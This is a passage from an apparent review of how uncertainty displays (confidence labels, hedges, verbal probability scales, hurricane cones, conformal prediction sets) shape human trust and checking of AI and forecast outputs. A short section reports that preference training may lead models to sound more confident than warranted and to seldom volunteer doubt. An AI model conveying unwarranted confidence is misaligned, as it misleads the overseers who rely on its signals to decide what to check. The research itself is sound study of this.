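The choice of number can easily change a decision. The reviewer described earlier can avoid losing 60 minutes to an error by doing a 5-minute check, and so should check whenever the chance of error exceeds about 8.3%. This example assumes that the check covers the whole answer and that any wrong claim would lose the reviewer 60 minutes. A reviewer who thinks 98% describes the whole answer, when it describes each claim, calculates an expected loss of 1.2 minutes and accepts the answer unchecked. The true expected loss is about 11 minutes, so the check is worth doing. But a nurse who needs only the dose from that answer should use the 98%.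 People in Eugene missed the same distinction, between rain at one house and rain somewhere in the area.

### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health or medical advice, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave.

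The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same confidence label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
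- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt
- no indicator

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

The confidence indicators had little influence even before people knew which answers were correct. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. An answer marked 30% or "low" confidence should presumably worry a reader, but people rated such answers well above the middle of the scale.

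Labels produced the highest trust, followed closely by source icons, and percentages produced the lowest. The gap between labels and percentages was only 0.13 standard deviations. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, so people don't necessarily place the most trust in the format they prefer. Higher trust is also not an advantage in itself when many of the answers are wrong. How accurate people thought the answers were did not differ significantly between any two displays.

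Once people learned whether the answer was right, the display no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness made a difference of almost two standard deviations. This is unsurprising, since people who already know whether an answer is right have little use for a clue about it. The display's small effects before people knew are more discouraging, because overseers usually have to decide at that stage.

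The experiment does not show how the displays would affect oversight. Participants had nothing to accept, reject or check, and each saw only one answer, so they could not learn how well the scores matched the chatbot's accuracy. The researchers also did not ask what participants thought 85% meant. The percentages may have had less effect because participants interpreted them differently, or because participants had little interest in a screenshot about someone else's plant.

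### Scores for answers, steps and words

One apparent remedy is to attach scores to smaller parts of an answer, so that people can see which parts are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 Americans who didn't work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI system that was right on four of them. Participants could follow links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

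Four groups of 48 people read the same AI answers with different displays of uncertainty. One group saw no uncertainty display. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could hover over any word for its exact score.

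These scores differed in meaning as well as in scale. The researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty about whole answers and about arguments, then adjusted the argument scores with a further calculation. The word scores came from token probabilities, which reflect wording as well as content, so a red word does not necessarily mark a doubtful claim.

| Uncertainty shown for | Final answer agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Correct final answers |
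|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 56% | 34% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 32% | 25% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Showing scores for individual words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that the extra agreement was concentrated on questions the AI had answered correctly. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. That seems plausible, because a few red words can make the rest of the text look safe.

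People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked less, though they did not agree with the AI more often. One explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information. The researchers think that people may have treated the diagram as a form of checking. If so, they made much the same assumption as the interviewee who thought that a confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer. The diagram also seems to have made people less sure of their own answers, even though it did not prompt them to check more. Their confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 among people who saw no uncertainty.

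The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the scores. It therefore does not show that finer scores are always harmful. The researchers also deliberately left overconfident scores uncorrected to reflect current systems. Better scores might have helped more, although the questions were hard enough that even people who searched carefully often got them wrong.

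### Wordings that name the class

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He began to say instead that three to five out of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious. For a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, the researchers propose adding that rain follows in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this forecast, and that the 30% does not describe where, how long or how much it will rain. They did not test this wording.

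In two studies with a total of 1,337 people in the UK and the US, Juanchich and Sirota (2016, *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*) found that naming the class improved understanding only when the forecast also specified the area. Both diagnoses of the original problem were therefore partly right, since people seem to need the class and the event together. Using a verbal probability instead of the percentage did not help.

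A simpler addition is the chance that the event will not happen. In the third experiment by Joslyn and colleagues, students who saw the chance of no rain next to the chance of rain were significantly less likely to misread the forecast. "A 70% chance of no rain" is hard to reconcile with the idea that rain is certain, even though it does not name a reference class.

Clearer wording doesn't necessarily improve decisions when the situation already leaves little room for confusion. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, students decided about equally well whether they were given "20% chance" or "20 out of 100 days like this," which specifies the days the number refers to.

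AI scores leave more room for confusion, and the class of answers a score refers to can be too broad. Suppose a system gives 600 answers a score of 85%, and 510 of them are right. The scores look well calibrated overall, but the system may have got only 60 of 100 medical answers right, and 450 of the other 500. A doctor who relies on the 85% is then using a figure based mostly on non-medical questions.

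A display for that doctor could read, "Of every 100 medical answers with this score, about 60 had no errors and 40 had at least one." This wording identifies the class of answers the percentage refers to, defines a correct answer as one with no errors, and includes the chance of failure. It also doesn't imply that the AI has checked this particular answer. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score represents, but neither their experiment nor the one by Villavicencio and colleagues tested such a sentence. A developer would have to check a large sample of the system's medical answers to write it truthfully.

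## Should uncertainty be stated in words or numbers?

Chatbots often express doubt with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", as most people do in conversation. These phrases leave more to interpretation than a percentage does. A reader may mistake which event "30%" or "unlikely" refers to, but with "unlikely" they also have to guess the probability.

### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried to solve this problem by defining its words for probability. Its reports use seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" (a probability below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). Each report includes a table of the definitions.

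Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the panel's probability phrases as intended. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability the panel had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values it could have meant. One group had no guidance, and another could consult the panel's table defining the phrases at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in each sentence, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

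The table alone helped only a little. For the four main phrases, people's ranges fell entirely within the panel's definitions 6% of the time without guidance and 13.5% of the time with the table. Printing numbers in the sentences worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

| Phrase | Panel's definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
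|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numbers, the typical reader treated "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same. The wording may explain part of this, because three of the six sentences that used these phrases also contained a "not". But readers also disagreed about "very likely", which a quarter of them took to mean less than 70% in a plain statement about past temperatures.

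On the panel's scale, "very likely to be correct" and "very unlikely to be wrong" mean the same thing. If reviewers read them as the people in this experiment did, the first would suggest a 14% chance of error and the second 33%. A reviewer who should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 8.3% would check in both cases, even if the true chance were 3% and checking were a waste of time.

The pattern holds beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. For the extreme phrases, printing the numerical range beside the words roughly doubled the share of estimates that matched the definition, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

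Even with the numbers in front of them, only about 40% of people gave a matching estimate. Budescu suggested to the news site SciDev.Net that some people had let their own views of the climate affect their answers (Verma, Howgego and Padma). Such answers counted as errors because people were asked only what the authors meant.

Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. He and his colleagues derived new cut-offs from American answers and applied them to answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's. Some of this gain arises because the new definitions give the extreme phrases wider ranges, which answers are more likely to fall within.

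### Direction and severity

Words also convey information besides probability. "There is a chance that this patch will fail" and "it is doubtful that this patch will fail" could both describe a 30% risk, but the first draws attention to failure and the second to success. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, call this property directionality and argue that it can influence what people think and do without their noticing. Numbers have the same problem to a lesser degree, as the wind advisory experiment showed.

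People also tend to read the same phrase as meaning a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Ripberger and colleagues discuss this effect in their review of weather research as the conflation of severity with probability. Suppose a coding agent warns that one command "might" delete a temporary file and another "might" delete a customer database. The operator should take more care over the database because the loss would be greater. But if the operator also reads "might" as more probable for the database, they count the severity twice and may stop commands that are worth running.

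### The case for words

Budescu and colleagues explain that the climate panel chose words because some of the events are hard to define, the sources of uncertainty are hard to measure, and scientists' estimates differ. "Likely" can cover all these estimates, whereas "74%" would suggest a precision that nobody has. Words also feel more natural to most people. In a chatbot's answer, a hedge is part of the sentence, so the reader sees it without checking a separate display.

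However, a word may be more or less vague than the evidence it describes. A quarter of readers took the sentence to mean a probability below 70%, but Budescu and colleagues doubt that any of the panel's authors had one that low in mind. A numerical range can show readers how imprecise an estimate is.

Research in other fields also favours numbers. In *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues examined 17 reviews of risk communication, most of them about health. They concluded that people generally understood risks better from numbers than from words, and that a combination might work best. One of the reviews, covering 84 studies, found that patients and volunteers judged risks less accurately, and thought them higher, when they read words than when they saw frequencies or grids of icons. These findings are about how well people understand risks, not the decisions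 they make.

### What hedges do to right and wrong answers

A hedge on an AI answer could lead people to reject good answers along with bad ones, or to reject mainly the bad ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran an early experiment that can tell these outcomes apart. In September 2023, they asked 404 American crowdworkers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers, half of them wrong, from Microsoft's AI search engine of the time.

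For two of those groups, half the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Correct answers overall |
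|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not significant. People in the first-person group followed fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones. Since the hedges were random, they gave no information about which answers were wrong, so the improvement probably came from extra checking. People in that group reported relying on their own web search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged answers.

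Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group makes hedges look less selective, because they lowered agreement with right answers as well as wrong ones. A first-person hedge lowered agreement by 3 or 4 percentage points for right answers and about 8 for wrong ones. An impersonal hedge lowered it by about 12 points for right answers and about 15 for wrong ones. People made up for the loss on right answers by accepting the unhedged ones slightly more often than people who never saw a hedge. All these separate figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

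Later work looked at the effect of aiming hedges at errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed recordings of a puzzle game to 210 people in the UK. In the game, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI (GPT-4.1) chooses a piece and places it on a board the person cannot see. Participants took the person's role and used the AI's message to decide whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the wrong piece about 64% of the time.

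| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

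People who saw only the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges then led people to reject many more wrong moves and few more right ones, but only because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them.

A real system has to decide where to hedge without knowing the answers. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged the moves on which the model's stated beliefs were most spread out, acceptance fell by 18 points for right moves and only 7 for wrong ones, compared with the description alone. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern is discouraging. Of the 42 moves this method hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly better than the 64% expected from hedging at random.

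### What readers infer from an explanation

A hedge is only one of the clues people use to judge an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty readers pick up. Its 301 American participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

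The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Readers of the ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. People's estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Their estimates were also higher when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Across all three models, people's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement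 of the answer and the model's confidence. The length of a long, fluent answer can therefore counteract a hedge at its start.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They divided the model's confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the responses that paired these levels with "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" respectively. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

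But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell from the matched wording when to doubt the model, but they knew too little to find a better answer. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why even random hedges helped them. A hedge is likely to help a reviewer most when they have the time and means to check the answer.

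### Do models use hedges consistently?

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". The figures it lists are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model uses these phrases interchangeably, people will rely on some answers more than others for no good reason.

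Whether words or numbers convey a model's uncertainty more accurately depends on how developers obtain the answers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale that ended at 5 for "certain". *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) likewise found that calibration generally got worse when models gave a bare probability, such as 0.95, instead of choosing from bands.

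Numbers did slightly better than words in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), but a separately trained program produced the numbers. A developer can make hedges consistent in a similar way, by calculating the confidence outside the conversation and using a fixed rule to choose the phrase.

Even with a consistent rule for hedging, a model would hedge many right answers. On realistic factual questions, confidence signals typically have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). In an example from that paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. If it hedged those answers instead, more than half of its right answers would carry a hedge.

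Training may also discourage models from hedging. Developers commonly ask people to choose between alternative answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models therefore learn to sound more convincing than they should. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary, *Relying on the Unreliable* argues that this training penalises expressions of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' results make that plausible, since people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges.

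Another possible cause is that once a model has produced an answer, it generates text that fits it. Steyvers and colleagues raise this possibility too, but they tested neither explanation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives the second some support, because it finds that the confidence models report depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is right.

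After preference training, models still seem able to report doubt when asked. Poelitz and colleagues cite evidence that such models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. But the models they tested seldom volunteered doubt. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the puzzle instructions, and GPT-5, which asked most often, did so on 16.7%.

### Giving the word and the number together

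The climate experiments give good evidence that people understand a phrase such as "very likely" better with a number beside it. With the numbers, speakers of different languages also interpreted the phrases more similarly. Readers paid attention to how precise the numbers were. When Budescu and colleagues printed a narrower range beside "very likely", the typical gap between people's lowest and highest values shrank from 23 points to 11.

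It is less clear that combining words and numbers improves decisions. The climate experiments asked people what a sentence meant but did not ask them to make a decision. The road-salting game paired a probability with advice, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the probability. Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels with percentages but did not test the two together, and neither did Kim, Steyvers, Poelitz or their respective colleagues.

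Including the number still helps in practice, because one phrase can cover outputs that call for different decisions. On the climate panel's scale, "very likely to be correct" covers every probability above 90%. The reviewer with the 8.3% error threshold should check an output at 90.5% and accept one at 95%, but both get the same phrase. The phrase gives people who dislike numbers a quick impression, but this reviewer can't use it alone to decide whether to check an output.

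Budescu and colleagues recommend building probability phrases from a single stem, such as "likely" and "very likely", so that their order is obvious. They would also remove the overlaps in the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". An AI display that followed this advice might read "Likely to be correct (70–80%)", with a program choosing the phrase based on a calibrated score.

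The explanation under that line would have to match it. If the display shows 60% and the text below it begins "The answer is clearly", the reader gets two conflicting signals. People in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had only the text to judge by and responded strongly to its tone and length, so a number at the top may not outweigh a confident paragraph.

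## Do ranges, answer sets and ensemble graphics help?

A single probability is enough when a question has two possible answers, such as whether the roads will freeze. Many forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. A hurricane can come ashore anywhere along hundreds of miles of coast, and an AI system labelling a photograph may choose from a thousand labels. Weather forecasters often show this kind of uncertainty as a range or a picture of possible outcomes. The nearest equivalent in AI is the prediction set, a list of candidate answers.

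### Ensembles and the hurricane cone

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting conditions grow as the forecast extends further ahead. Weather services therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points. These runs form an ensemble, and the spread between them shows the uncertainty. If 12 of 50 runs end with a temperature below freezing, the raw probability of freezing is 24%.

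The best-known picture of forecast uncertainty is probably the US National Hurricane Center's hurricane cone. In its long-standing form, forecasters draw a circle around the storm centre's expected position at each of several future times. Each circle is large enough to have contained the storm's actual centre in two-thirds of their forecasts over the previous five years. The cone joins the circles and widens because forecasts for later days have larger errors. Its width comes from past errors, not from an ensemble, so two Atlantic storms in the same season get circles of the same size even if one is much harder to predict.

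The cone shows where the centre of the storm may go, not how big the storm is. Dangerous wind and flooding often reach well beyond the cone's edge, and the centre itself leaves the cone in about a third of cases.

People misread the cone in several ways. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) studied the Florida hurricanes of 2004 in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*. The line down the middle of the cone had pointed to Tampa, but Hurricane Charley came ashore well to the south. The landfall was inside the cone, but many people had paid attention only to the line. Others treat the cone's edge as a boundary between danger and safety.

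Another mistake is to think that the storm grows as the cone widens. In *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) compared cones with sets of individual tracks. People who saw a cone tended to make this mistake. Those who saw the tracks made judgments closer to the real distribution of possible paths, with the danger highest where the lines were densest and fading gradually towards the outside.

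However, the tracks introduced a different error. *The Powerful Influence of Marks* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and Thompson, 2020) found that people expected more damage at a place when a track crossed it than when it lay between tracks. The tracks are a sample of possible paths, so whether one crosses a particular town is largely luck. Changing the number of tracks and explaining what they meant each reduced the error, but neither removed it. A reviewer who sees a few of a chatbot's sampled answers could similarly give too much weight to the one that matches their own guess.

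### Ranges and dots

People can mistake even a simple range for a definite forecast. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013), people saw temperature forecasts with a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. When the range appeared as a bracket on a graphic, many took its two ends to be the daytime high and the night-time low. Joslyn and Savelli later named this mistake the deterministic construal error. Writing the range in words caused much less confusion.

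People can use a range if they know what it means. Students in the original road-salting experiment were able to use a standard error, but they had instructions. Readers also still have to do some arithmetic. Suppose a forecast gives 35°F with a 90% range of 29°F to 41°F. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of freezing is about 21%, but hardly anyone could work that out in their head.

A quantile dotplot lets the reader count dots instead of doing this arithmetic. It shows the forecast as, say, 50 dots along a scale, each standing for a 2% chance. For the forecast above, about ten dots would lie below freezing. In the later road-salting game, a player following the 17% rule could spread salt if nine or more dots were below 32°F.

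Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested dotplots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). People decided when to catch a bus, with rewards that depended on their choices. Those with a 50-dot display earned 97% of the expected reward from the best possible choices, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Their choices were also more consistent. Written probabilities worked less well, and their effectiveness depended on which interval the text described.

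The same display would suit an AI system that predicts a quantity, such as how long a job or a hospital stay will last. It cannot show a set of answers such as "wolf" and "husky", which have no natural order.

### How conformal prediction builds an answer set

When the possible answers have no natural order, developers can use conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of answers that is guaranteed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. The set is sized much as forecasters size the hurricane cone, by measuring the errors in past predictions and making it large enough to cover a chosen share of them.

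Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time and has 99 cases with known answers, none of which the model saw in training. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each of the 99 cases, take the probability the model gave to the true answer and subtract it from 1. A true answer with a probability of 0.70 scores 0.30. High scores mark cases where the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.
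3. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. This becomes the cut-off for new cases.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two. If it gives them 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the set contains only the first. Larger sets therefore indicate more uncertainty, whereas the hurricane cone has the same width whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast.

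If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. The set includes the true answer when that rank is 90th or better, which happens 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A poor model still achieves 90% coverage, but its sets have to be longer.

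The 90% coverage guarantee holds only on average over cases, so the problem of reference classes returns. A system with 95% coverage on 800 common cases and 70% on 200 rare ones has exactly 90% coverage overall, but a reviewer who works only on the rare cases gets sets that omit the correct answer 30% of the time.

The guarantee also stops holding when new cases differ from the old ones. With only 99 calibration cases, chance alone can easily put a particular system's long-run coverage about 3 points above or below 90%.

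### Do answer sets make people more accurate?

The effect of a set's length depends on what the user knows. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Moving from two-answer sets with 90% coverage to eight-answer sets with 98% coverage would raise the expert's accuracy from 90% to 98% but lower the guesser's from 45% to about 12%. Real people presumably fall somewhere between the two.

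*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a highlighted name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no help, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw conformal sets, which varied in length. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the right answer, and told participants how often that was. Participants could choose an answer outside the list, and learned the right answer after each choice.

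Conformal sets led to significantly higher accuracy than fixed lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The gain over no help was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists of three. The sets made people faster at classifying names but did not consistently save time.

The conformal sets were shorter on average than the fixed lists (1.7 to 2.5 answers), and their length showed how confident the model was. Cresswell and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of these two advantages. Most of the benefit came from sets with a single answer, where a fixed list would have added two distracting answers. In a follow-up on the emotion task, a less efficient method produced slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mostly because fewer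 sets had only one answer.

People did not treat the edge of a set as a hard boundary. On the photograph task, the stated coverage was 94%, and people chose from the set 95% of the time. The two figures were similarly close on the other tasks. This is encouraging compared with the hurricane cone, but it doesn't show that people left the set when it lacked the correct answer.

The trial also had no group that saw the model's single best answer, with or without a confidence score, which is the comparison a designer would most want. On the emotion task, the model's best answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with sets. People with sets also did worse than the model alone on names. They did better than the model on photographs, but so did people without help. For accuracy alone, it would have been better to let the model label the emotions and names by itself.

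### Familiar and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include single answers. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images from a list of 1,000 possible labels. Four of the images resembled those the model was trained on. The researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the training images and harder for people to label. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct label.

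One group had no AI help. The other groups saw the model's top answer with its confidence score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. The table gives estimated accuracy for four kinds of image.

| Images | Average set length | Top answer with score | Top ten with scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
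| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets did best on hard images and worst on easy ones. On the easy images, every display contained the right label, so a longer list could only hinder people. On the hard corrupted images, the model's top answer was almost always wrong. The sets grew long enough to include the right label 90% of the time, but people often failed to find it. Even on the familiar images, 60% of the wrong answers people gave with sets were to images whose set included the right label.

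People sometimes did just as well without AI. On the hard corrupted images with the longest sets, people without AI were right 52.2% of the time, about the same as people shown a set of 91 labels. Seeing the AI's top answer or top ten answers made people less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions in such cases.

These results seem to favour sets more than everyday use would. An image counted as hard if the model gave the correct label a probability below roughly one half, so the model's top answer was bound to do poorly on hard images. A working system could not sort images this way because it would need the correct labels. The researchers also made half the images hard and three-quarters of them corrupted. Even with that mix, overall accuracy was only slightly higher with sets (66%) than with ten answers (64%) or one (63%), compared with 41%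 without help. In a workplace where most cases are easy, a single answer might well give the highest accuracy.

The coverage on corrupted images was also partly luck. Conformal prediction no longer guarantees coverage once the images change, and Zhang and colleagues found that coverage on other samples of corrupted images was closer to 80%. Other kinds of change could reduce it much further. The method they used happened to produce longer sets for blurred and snowy images, but a model can also be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar, and the set would then be short and misleading.

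Participants did not seem to notice which display helped them most. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, they offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.70 for a single answer.

### Making people choose from the set

In both of these experiments, people could reject the whole set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when people cannot. Their 2,751 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers in total. In the strict version, participants had to pick an answer from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and give a different answer.

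The strict version produced higher accuracy than the lenient version at every sensible level of coverage, even though a person whose set omits the right answer is certain to be wrong. Presumably people who chose an answer outside the set gave up a right answer more often than they avoided a wrong one. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%, so they generally had good reason to defer to it.

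The researchers also searched for the coverage level at which people made the fewest mistakes, rather than fixing it at a conventional level such as 90%. Lower coverage makes the sets shorter but raises the risk of leaving out the answer. Simulations in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) suggest that sets chosen directly to help a person decide can beat conformal ones.

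*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to actions, bringing it closer to an operator's work. In the study's game, 1,600 people fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles by choosing one burning tile at a time to put out. An AI agent rated every burning tile, and players could choose only among tiles rated close to the best. The researchers varied how close the ratings had to be, from allowing only the best tile to allowing any burning tile.

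At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people who could choose any tile, and about 2% better than the AI alone. The 2% gain is more interesting because it is a case of complementarity. It may be a slight overestimate, since the researchers picked the best of dozens of settings after seeing the results, although a test on a band of settings near the best also found a significant difference. These action sets are not conformal and are not guaranteed to contain the best move.

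Restricting choices is harder to justify for oversight than for a game. An overseer who must choose from the AI's list cannot reject the AI when every answer on the list is wrong, which is when a human check is most valuable. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines cases where people would have been right without such a system but are wrong with it. Average accuracy can improve even when there are many such cases. None of these experiments tried a less drastic design that lets people choose an answer outside the set but asks them for a reason.

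### Who benefits from the sets

Because coverage is an average, sets can contain the right answer more often for some groups than for others. One proposed remedy is to calibrate each group separately so that coverage is equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this in a second trial, with 600 people, and found that it made matters worse.

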